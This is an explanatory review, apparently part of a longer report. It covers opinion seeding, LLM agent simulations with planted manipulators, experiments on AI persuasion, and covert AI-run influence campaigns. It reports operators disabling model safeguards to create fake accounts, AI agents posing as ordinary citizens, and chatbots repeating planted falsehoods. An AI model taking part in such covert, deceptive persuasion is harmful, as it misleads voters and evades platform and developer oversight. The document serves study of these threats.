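Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already heavily urging people to vote. The message again raised turnout among people who saw it and among their close friends, and the total effect on friends was probably larger than the direct effect. Facebook employees co-wrote both papers, and nobody could repeat the experiment without the company's cooperation.

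### From open campaigns to covert persuasion

None of these trials tried to change which side people took on a political issue. Facebook's message raised turnout without favouring a party. Airoldi and Christakis list other network trials on microfinance, vitamins, fortified salt, farming, after-school tutoring and bullying, none of which is a political controversy. In their own trial, only five of the 117 measures concerned attitudes.

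The campaigns also met little organised resistance. A villager who heard about a free phone gained by believing it and lost nothing by passing it on, and no rival campaign told her it was a trick. Political messages, by contrast, reach people who may already hold a view and may hear the other side's reply. A trial without opponents corresponds to the models with a single fixed voice, in which seeding works best.

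Villagers and students knew the seeds, who used their own names and promoted causes they could defend to a neighbour. Participants in the Honduran trials had also consented. A planted account starts without the trust these seeds had, and it can lose any trust it gains if it is exposed. The gossips' advantage came partly from qualities that neighbours had learned to recognise over years, which an operator abroad would struggle to find or imitate.

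In the Facebook experiment, all the detectable spillover in actual voting came from close friends, who probably also met face to face. Ordinary online friends changed only what people announced, and a planted account is at best an ordinary online friend. If the same holds for opinions, planted accounts would affect what people say in public more than what they do in private. This is a guess, because the experiment measured turnout rather than opinions.

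The trials also provide little evidence of how long an effect lasts. Kim and colleagues surveyed villagers four to six weeks after handing out the products, and Airoldi and Christakis took their final measurements shortly after the health workers' monthly visits ended.

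## How do simulated populations of language models respond to seeding?

In a simulation, researchers can test a hidden seed against an organised opponent and follow the population long after the campaign ends, without deceiving anyone. Classical models allow this too, but they represent a message only as a number to be averaged. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) argue in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* that such models leave out a message's wording and emotional tone and the reader's character. Several research groups have therefore replaced the numerical agents with large language models (LLMs) that write posts and react to one another's.

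### One round of a simulation

In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' simulation, each agent has an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity.

1. The software picks an agent at random, favouring active ones.
2. A language model receives the topic and the strength of that agent's opinion, and writes a post of one to three sentences.
3. The post goes to all the agent's followers.
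4. For each follower, the model receives the post along with the follower's current opinion and stubbornness, and returns a single number, which becomes the follower's new opinion.
5. Everybody else's opinion stays the same.

For example, an agent at −0.9 posted that remote working damages collaboration and team culture. The language model then determines how far a follower moves, without a formula. Its prompt gives stubbornness as a number and includes a note that higher levels limit movement. The researchers warn that small changes to a prompt may influence the results.

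*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) uses a different kind of round, in which two neighbours debate whether a ship is still the same ship once every part has been replaced. One agent makes its case, and the other accepts, rejects or ignores it. An agent that accepts moves one step closer to the other's position on a seven-point scale, and an agent that rejects moves one step further away.

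### A handful of manipulators

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues then turned two, four or six agents into manipulators on networks taken from Twitter and Reddit. Most of their simulations used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They measured polarization as the variance of opinions and extremization as their average distance from 0. If everyone moved to 1, polarization would be zero and extremization would be at its maximum.

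They picked manipulators at random, by number of followers, by betweenness (how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others), or with a "community-aware" method. The community-aware method favours large communities whose average opinion is moderate. A community of 100 agents with an average of 0.2 scores (1 − 0.2) × 100 = 80, while one with an average of 0.8 scores 20. The method alternates between communities that lean in opposite directions, and picks agents who have many followers and already lean the same way as those around them. It raised polarization more than the other three. Tu and colleagues also found, with numerical agents, that a platform's most popular users are a poor choice for sowing discord.

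Every manipulator started at the extreme of its own side, −1 or 1. Persistent manipulators stayed there and posted as actively as the simulation allowed. Susceptible ones got a smaller boost to their activity and stubbornness, and others could still change their opinions. Persistent manipulators raised polarization much more, while networks with susceptible ones often drifted back towards the baseline, a run of the same network with no manipulators. More manipulators made polarization rise faster and end higher. These effects had the same direction across three models and three topics, though their size varied.

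The results section shows the increases only as curves, so it is more useful for ranking the attacks than for estimating the damage. The variance also includes the manipulators' own opinions. In a network of 500 agents who all start at 0, moving three agents to each extreme adds 6/500, or 0.012, to the variance before anyone has read a post.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to appoint moderators who either always posted neutral content or took the side opposite to their neighbours. The contrarian moderators generally worked better during an attack, but without an attack they could increase polarization. The second was to change the platform for everybody by mixing in neutral or randomly chosen older posts, adding ties between strangers, hiding half of the extreme posts from each reader, or making all agents more active.

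Making everyone more active had a notable effect, probably because it reduced the manipulators' share of posts. For example, if 94 agents have an activity level of 0.1 and six manipulators have a level of 1, the manipulators write 6/15.4, or 39%, of the posts. Raising the other agents' level to 0.6 cuts that share to about 10%. Even so, polarization generally stayed above the baseline under every remedy.

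### Two campaigns and a run without either

Seeding experiments on populations of language models need a baseline because the agents' opinions shift even without a campaign. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, ran 30 agents, each following four others. An agent's opinion was a short text, which it rewrote every round after reading the texts of the agents it followed. Two campaigners, also language models, argued for and against a claim. Each could send 250 messages over 25 rounds, one recipient at a time, and eight rounds without campaign messages followed. Another model later scored the texts from −1 (rejects the claim) to 1 (accepts it). Nasim and Fay paired every campaign run with a run that had the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no campaign.

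In the runs without a campaign, the average opinion fell by 0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality. The starting attitudes were identical for all eight claims, so the difference must come from how the model treats each claim. On MMR, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total movement when both campaigns ran. Without the campaign-free twin runs, the drift would have been attributed to the campaign against the claim.

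The campaigners did not always argue the side they had been given. On MMR, 97% of the messages from the campaigner assigned to support the claim argued against it, so both campaigns were debunking it. The campaigner assigned to support the claim that 5G harms health asserted it in only 7% of its messages. On child mortality, 58% of the opposing campaigner's messages supported the claim, and its solo campaign raised acceptance by 0.21. Both campaigners mostly argued their assigned sides on genetically modified food and the three contested claims, such as whether remote work lowers productivity. When each campaign ran alone, the two pushed opinion in opposite directions only on the three contested claims.

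*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) found a similar drift in 480 two-agent debates about climate change. Agents assigned to blame natural causes rated their own position at an average of 2.59 before the debate and 3.89 after it, on a scale from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human activity). An extra instruction to manipulate and persuade had no consistent effect. The drift was strong when OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played the persuader, but weak or reversed in some pairings when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did. A model may therefore not argue the position an operator assigns it, but defenders can't rely on every model to refuse.

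Nasim and Fay also varied when each side spent its budget in campaigns over the contested claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions. The supporting campaign gained 0.15 when it spent early and its opponent spent late, but only 0.03 when both spent late. The supporting campaign did best with a different schedule from its opponent's, while the opponent did best by matching an early or late campaign. Under every pair of schedules, therefore, at least one side could gain by switching alone. When they replayed the same deliveries to numerical agents with bounded confidence, both sides did best by spending late.

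The timing result is tentative. Most combinations of schedules had only eight runs, and a stable pair appeared in about a fifth of the resampled data sets. On average, the supporting campaign gained 0.042 more when the schedules differed than when they matched, but the 95% interval for that gap just reaches zero. However, the pattern recurred on a second claim and on a network divided into two camps.

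The two studies found different effects on polarization. In Nasim and Fay's simulations, every campaign left opinions less spread out than in its twin run, on all eight claims. Differences in design probably explain most of the disparity. Nasim and Fay's campaigners send everyone the same argument, which moves the agents furthest from it most, whereas Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues planted fixed extremists on both sides, inside communities that already leaned their way. A language-model campaign may therefore widen or narrow disagreement, depending on what its operator wants and how opinion is distributed at the start.

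### Committed minorities among AI agents

In some simulations, AI agents need only agree on something arbitrary, such as a name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a version of the naming game that people had played in the tipping experiment. Randomly paired agents each chose a letter, scoring 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five exchanges, and its prompt did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so by about round 15.

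Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at first. The preference appeared once agents had a mixed record. With the letters Q and M, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this asymmetry, but repeated across the group it was enough to make M the usual winner.

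The researchers then added agents who never gave up the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. (In the experiment with people, the tipping point was near 25%.)

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied agents that can talk only to their neighbours. To simulate 10,000 agents without querying a live model each time, they used tables, extracted earlier from four models, that give the probability of each word for every possible memory. The words came in 11 pairs, such as "old" and "young". The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

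| Position of the committed agents | Median critical share, network with large hubs | Median critical share, nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The large differences in the first column mostly disappear if one counts conversations instead of agents. Each exchange takes place along a randomly drawn tie, so an agent with 55 ties has about 13 exchanges per round and an agent with four has about one. Based on the network's published figures, the best-connected 2.5% of agents, the least-connected 35% and a random 16% each fill about 16% of all places in conversations. A committed group on this network seems to need roughly a sixth of those places, and hubs reach that share with the fewest agents.

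Results varied widely around these medians. Some conventions among Llama agents collapsed with no committed agents. In seven cases, all with committed agents in the least-connected positions, the convention changed only when every agent was committed. Placing the agents on a sparse network made conventions easier to overturn for most models, but harder to overturn in a Llama population that already used its preferred word.

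### Beliefs resist committed agents better than names do

Agents in the naming game have no reason to prefer one word to another. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, instead studied agents' confidence in factual claims. He measured how each of eight small open models revised its confidence after hearing one peer, then used those measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. Depending on the model, between 5% and 24% of responses moved away from the peer's opinion, which no averaging rule can reproduce.

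When 10% of the agents were permanently 95% confident in a claim, the population's average moved by at most 0.15. But the committed agents prevented agreement. Among Llama agents, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to zero. Stewart and colleagues' bots had a similar effect in the voting game with people.

The shape of the network explained almost none of the final average, although it matters in the naming game. But Dhayalkar did not vary where the committed agents were placed in the network, so his result does not rule out an advantage for hubs. Each model's own drift mattered far more than the network's shape. Populations of four of the eight models ended up believing false claims, and one model's final confidence ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 depending only on whether the messages sounded assertive or hedged.

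Influence can also fade as one agent passes its conclusion to the next. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) describes an experiment in which chains of three agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in recall votes. All the agents read the same official evidence, and the first also read ten real social media comments, eight of them in favour of recall. The comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the third agent the shift had shrunk by 54%, to 0.078, because later agents partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. Comments against recall had a weaker effect.

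Only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, and the verdicts shifted even when the explanations repeated nothing. A supervisor who searched the explanations for planted claims would therefore miss most of the influence. Letting only one agent read untrusted material reduced the influence that reached the end of the chain but did not eliminate it.

### Models of people and networks of machines

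The agents in these simulations agree too easily, which is a serious defect for predicting how people respond to seeding. Nasim and Fay cite a benchmark of human group discussions on more than 100 topics, in which language models playing the participants converged too much. In Nasim and Fay's own runs without a campaign, the variance of opinions fell by 29% to 45%. Agents don't always converge, though. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports that agents split into camps when they chose their own contacts, but that one camp dominated when the researchers imposed a random or fixed network.

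The agents also return to opinions that nobody assigned to them. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, and tested which classical rule best predicted their opinions. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule did no better than DeGroot's. Adding a pull towards a default opinion b, the same for every agent, cut the error in predicting the average by up to 88%:

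z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ_0 z(0) + λ_b b.

Here W z(t) averages an agent's current opinion with those of its contacts, z(0) is its starting opinion, and the three weights add up to 1. The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned stance.

For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the default opinion was 0.85 with a weight of 0.29, while contacts' opinions had a weight of only 0.004. If every agent started at −1, fully opposed, the fitted equation predicts that they would all end up at about 0.6, in favour. A seed could hardly affect such a population, because the agents' opinions barely depend on each other. For Google's Gemma 3, contacts' opinions had a weight of 0.16 on the same topic, so a seed would have more influence. The default may partly result from the prompts or the way the researchers measured opinions, but those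 effects could distort a forecast about people just as badly.

Simulated populations can thus suggest hypotheses about people, such as the idea that the best time to campaign depends on when the opponent does, but they can't confirm those hypotheses. Probine and colleagues caution against substituting simulated populations for human ones without independent validation, and Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as proxies for people at all. Each of Nasim and Fay's agents has a single text that serves as both its private belief and its public statement, so it can't stay silent or say what it doesn't believe. Much of the influence described earlier works through people doing one or the other.

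Simulations give direct evidence about networks of AI agents, because the simulated agents are themselves AI agents. Such networks already exist on Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, where hundreds of thousands of them form communities with a steep hierarchy. Passaro and colleagues' results suggest that the agents at the top would be the easiest to imitate or capture. But most of the studies used small or older models, groups of a few dozen, or simplified tasks, and nearly every result changed with the model. Finding out how easily a particular network would tip therefore requires testing that network, and retesting it whenever its operator changes the model.

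## Do tailored messages and covert campaigns change political opinions?

An opinion spreads from a seed only if somebody changes their mind, or at least what they say. The field trials hardly covered political opinions, and the most precise measurements of how these change come from experiments in which one person receives one message.

### One message, one person

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, some of them see a persuasive message, and then everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the average ratings of people who saw the message and people who didn't. An effect of ten points could mean that everyone who saw the message moved by ten points, or that one in ten of them went from complete opposition to complete support and the rest didn't move.

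Campaign advertisements have little effect on which candidate people choose. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. One viewing changed people's choice of candidate by about 0.7 percentage points on average, and attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

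Opinions on policy are easier to shift than choices of candidate, perhaps because most people choose a candidate by party, but their party doesn't settle what they think about a particular regulation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved readers by about seven points. Discussing the issue with the model, for nine minutes on average, moved people by about ten.

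Conversations with chatbots can also change voters' views of candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues report that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

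### What tailoring adds

Microtargeting means using data about individuals to choose messages or recipients. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin and colleagues tested which advertisements worked best on which kinds of people, then showed people the ads chosen for their kind. This beat other strategies by at least 70% on average when all the messages concerned the same policy. But most of the advantage came from one of the two policies tested, and matching ads to more than one personal characteristic added nothing.

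Personalisation added even less to AI conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving models a participant's starting opinion and her explanation of it, training models on this information along with age, gender and party, and using the same data to select replies. Across these methods, personalisation raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. One reason may be that any conversation is already somewhat tailored. A person who says she worries about rents gets an answer about rents, even from a model that knows nothing else about her.

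The number of factual claims the models made mattered more. Researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values. Telling the model to provide information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a campaign that selects for persuasion may spread falsehoods unintentionally.

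Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But differences in later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by more than three points. Training a small, freely downloadable model to persuade raised its effect from about six points to nine, at least matching the older GPT-4o, so a campaign does not need access to the most advanced models.

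### Against debating champions

By 2026, the best AI models were more persuasive in text conversations than any group of people they had been tested against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched British participants with either an AI or a human persuader, and compared both with a non-political chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

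| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

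The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A planted account that leaves two-sentence comments would therefore lose much of this advantage. It might still argue as well as a coached champion debater, whom most campaigns could not afford to hire.

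In a separate experiment, the same team found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Persuading someone to donate to a popular charity is easier than persuading them to vote for an opposing party, but the result does show that AI can influence what people do as well as the opinions they report.

### From the experiment to the feed

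A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a ten-point shift had shrunk to about four points. That is durable by the standards of political persuasion. The decay still matters for models such as Friedkin and Johnsen's, which treat a changed private view as permanent, because a seed who drifts back towards her old opinion has less and less of the change to pass on.

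The experiments also guarantee an audience, which campaigns have to win. Suppose a campaign shows a link to its chatbot to a million people, and 1% of them have the conversation. If those 10,000 people move by ten points, the average across the million moves by 0.1 points, and by about 0.04 a month later. If the people who click are mostly those who already agree, the true figure is smaller still. Researchers call this the problem of forced exposure, although Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were free to stop after two exchanges without losing pay and on average stayed for seven. (University of Zurich researchers tested AI comments in a natural setting, a debating forum on Reddit, but they did it by deceiving its members.)

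Spillover would have to make up the difference, and none of these experiments measured spillover. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, spillover can do this only if some ties are stronger in one direction than in the other, like those between a celebrity and her followers.

In a real election, both sides can use the same tools. The experiments mostly test one side's persuasion without an opponent, so they provide little evidence of how much of the effect remains when a voter hears both sides.

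### The Russian operation of 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. This operation remains the best-measured covert campaign because Eady and colleagues had surveyed the same people more than once during the election campaign and could link their answers to Twitter data. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (2023), they worked out which of the agency's posts could have appeared in the feeds of nearly 1,500 American users, then looked for a link between exposure and changes in opinion.

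One percent of users accounted for most of the exposure to the Russian posts, and exposure was heaviest among people who strongly identified as Republicans. Posts from ordinary news media and American politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. Exposure had no detectable effect on attitudes, voting or polarization.

The design could have detected a large effect on ordinary users but not a small one. If the researchers had split 1,500 people into two halves and compared a yes-or-no answer, the difference would have had a standard error of about 2.6 points, so anything under about five points could be chance. Interviewing the same people twice makes the estimate considerably more precise, because their first answers predict most of their second. But the election was decided by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, and no survey of this size could detect a shift that small. The heaviest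 recipients are also hard to study, since 1% of the sample is only about 15 people.

Exposure to the Russian posts was not random either. People who follow partisan accounts are usually already moving in that direction, which would make a campaign look more effective than it was. The lack of any relationship is therefore more convincing than it might seem. But strong Republicans who already intended to vote for Trump had little room to move further toward him.

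The study also covered only Twitter. It left out the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram, and the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, which reached the public mainly through journalists. The finding that the Twitter posts had no detectable effect is solid, but the study does not support the broader claim that Russian interference changed nothing in 2016.

### Paying people who already have an audience

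A campaign that has trouble finding an audience, as the 2016 operation did, can pay people who already have one. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which journalists quickly identified as Tenet Media. The company had hired well-known right-wing commentators to make videos. According to the indictment, one contract was worth $400,000 a month, and the commentators were told that the money came from a rich European investor, who did not exist. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, several of whom said that they had been deceived and had kept control of what they said.

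These were paid seeds who did not know who was paying them. Their followers knew even less, so they could not take the funding into account when judging the message.

Nearly 2,000 videos drew about 16 million views on YouTube. That is some 8,000 views per video at roughly 60 cents per view, an unimpressive return for people with large followings. The commentators already held strong opinions and were already broadcasting them, so the effect of the payments is the difference between what they said and what they would have said anyway. No one has measured that difference or how viewers responded to it.

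Later Russian campaigns have also relied on influencers, and researchers at Clemson University have found a way to measure part of the effect. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, about a campaign known as Storm-1516. Its operators invent a story, place it online, and use influencers to introduce it to communities that would like it to be true. Members then repeat it without knowing its origin.

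The researchers followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Each story contained a word that hardly anyone had used in connection with him, such as "yacht". The researchers could then measure the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained the word before and after the story's launch. On average, about 8% of the posts about him in the week after a launch concerned the invented story.

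Word counts are better evidence than view counts because they have a baseline and include people whom the campaign never paid. But they also include the influencers themselves and people who are mocking or debunking the story. The researchers chose well-documented stories, so if failed stories are less likely to be documented, 8% is too high for the average attempt.

Linvill argues that changing the subject can be as powerful as changing minds, partly because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. This is plausible, and the resident on the falsely unanimous street makes the same mistake. But counting posts cannot test a claim about what policymakers believe.

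### Campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2026, the New York Times revealed campaigns run by AI agents, which removed most of the human labour. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) relied on US officials and security researchers, many of them unnamed. These sources said that in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from opening fake accounts. According to the longer text that ChinaTechNews reprinted, the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted memes hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

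Meta had described what appears to be the same network three weeks earlier, in less dramatic terms. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the company removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers. The operators had used AI to make some of the content and had proposed joint posts to prominent politicians and news outlets, none of whom agreed. Meta called the network's reach moderate and its engagement "meaningful but limited". If the two reports describe one network, the claim that agents ran it from start to finish rests on the Times's sources.

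One of the Israeli campaigns in the Times report involved IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. Its agents commented on posts about Israel's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. A co-founder told the newspaper that this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement. He had an interest in playing the matter down, but the high share of unusable accounts suggests that operating the agents autonomously was harder than just running a model.

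Meta found generative AI in every covert network covered by its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), but the networks' audiences differed enormously.

| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, for hire, aimed at eight countries | 1,259 accounts, 4 Pages | 248,000 on Instagram, 32,500 for Pages | about $100 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, aimed at France and West and Central Africa | 14 accounts, 24 Pages | 5,400 on Instagram, 184,200 for Pages | about $21,400 |
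| Russia, aimed at Hungary before its election | 6 accounts, 4 Pages | 15,200 for Pages | about $1,400 |
| Russia, promoting the sham Burke Institute | 15 accounts, 9 Pages | 200 on Instagram, 200 for Pages | about $6,400 |

The Burke Institute's operators had AI-written posts, invented people with matching photographs and videos, and their own index of national sovereignty, but they spent at least $16 on advertising for each follower they gained on Meta's platforms. The network run from France and Spain spent about 11 cents per follower because it offered something people wanted to follow, building its audience first with non-political patriotic posts. The follower counts may also include other fake accounts, especially in the Israeli network, which used automated commenters to make its main accounts look popular.

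One Russian contractor's campaign ran opinion polls alongside its propaganda. It paid to promote flattering articles about the Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev while asking Americans whether they viewed him positively. The operators may therefore have better data on the campaign's effect than anyone who has investigated it, although many of its polls used leading questions.

### What the AI companies saw

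OpenAI and Anthropic can see these operations while operators are still writing the material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, named the Russian front in Latin America "Dark Clark" and the Iranian network of invented journalists "Bogus Bylines". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its six-level impact scale, on which few campaigns rise above 2.

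The Russian operators earned their rating mainly through the reactions they provoked. During protests in Bolivia in May, they circulated a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it, which suggests it thought enough people had heard the rumour to make it worth answering. View counts alone would not show this. We can't tell from the denial how many people believed the rumour, and the denial may have spread it further. Another fake recording had Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. The Iranian articles, though published in real outlets, often attracted few comments or reactions on social media.

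Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reports that nine of the cases were influence campaigns, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and used them to push one political view for a week. DiResta adds that Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor of Russia's Sputnik news agency in Moldova used it to produce articles. These cases show what operators can now produce. Their effect on opinion is harder to see, because Anthropic can watch a campaign being built but the audience is on other companies' platforms.

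### Production and persuasion

DiResta cautions that better production is not yet proof that the material persuades people. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps operators write and translate more but does not help with their main difficulty, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way (KQED, *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*). According to CFR's commentary on the Burke Institute, AI was speeding up such operations but not completely transforming them.

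Some evidence suggests that states have not used AI to post more. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a report by Two Six Technologies, which tracks influence operations, reports that Russian and Chinese fake accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company found no widespread use of AI agents to create accounts. These figures cover only accounts that the company recognised as fake, so the fall in posting could also mean that more convincing fakes now escape notice.

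People who expect AI to change the outcome cite the conversation experiments. A human persuader who spends 14 minutes on each conversation can talk to about 34 people in an eight-hour day, so reaching a million would take more than 29,000 working days. Software has no such limit. Schroeder and colleagues' warning about AI swarms relies heavily on this, since a swarm could argue with each person separately as well as post to everyone. But each of the million people must still give up 14 minutes, so the dispute depends largely on whether a covert operator can get strangers to stay and talk. There is little sign of this in the 2026 campaigns, whose agents mostly posted memes and left comments. These are more like the experiments' static messages than their conversations.

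Chatbots that people already trust may offer a way round this, because the audience comes to them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video, linked to Russia, that appeared the day after early voting began in Texas in October 2026. It falsely accused a Senate candidate of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. An operator who gets a claim into such answers does not need followers, a credible persona or a willing stranger. The experiments show that people change their opinions when a chatbot offers them claims presented as facts, whether or not they are true. Nobody has measured how many Texans asked about the video, what answer they received, or whether it changed their vote.

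## What do ranking algorithms and filter bubbles add?

Covert campaigns struggle to get their messages seen, while platforms decide which posts people see. A platform can change whose views people see most by ranking posts differently, without persuading, paying or planting anyone.

### How ranking gives a voice its weight

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. An engagement-based feed predicts how the user will react to each post and puts those most likely to get a reaction at the top. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

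Suppose a platform gives a post one point for a like and ten for a reply. A pleasant post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A provocative post with a 2% chance of each scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would like it.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, ranking changes the weights of the ties. Take a reader with an innate opinion of 0 who gives weight 1 to that opinion and to each of two accounts, one that always says 1 and one that always says 0. Her expressed opinion is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. If the platform shows her nine posts from the first account for every one from the second, and she reads as much as before, the accounts' weights become 1.8 and 0.2. Her expressed opinion rises to 1.8/3 = 0.6, although neither account has changed what it says.

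In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from each user's chronological feed. The median tweet was 15 hours old in the ranked feeds and an hour and a half old in the chronological ones, and 43% of the ranked tweets came from accounts the user did not follow. Tweets from the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones.

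A chronological feed is also biased, because it favours accounts that post often, as news organisations do. Algorithmic amplification therefore always means extra reach compared with a particular baseline, and an account can gain reach against one baseline while losing it against another.

### Bubbles made by software and chambers made by people

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the idea of the filter bubble, where personalised selection shows people mostly what fits their existing views. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the feared result as isolation from diverse perspectives. People in an echo chamber also hear mostly their own side, but because they chose like-minded contacts. The two can look the same to the person inside, so researchers tell them apart by comparing a ranked feed with one that depends only on whom the user follows.

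The Twitter audit's comparison of chronological and ranked feeds went against the filter bubble theory. Right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in left-leaning users' chronological feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both. The accounts that left-leaning users followed had created something of an echo chamber, which ranking slightly weakened.

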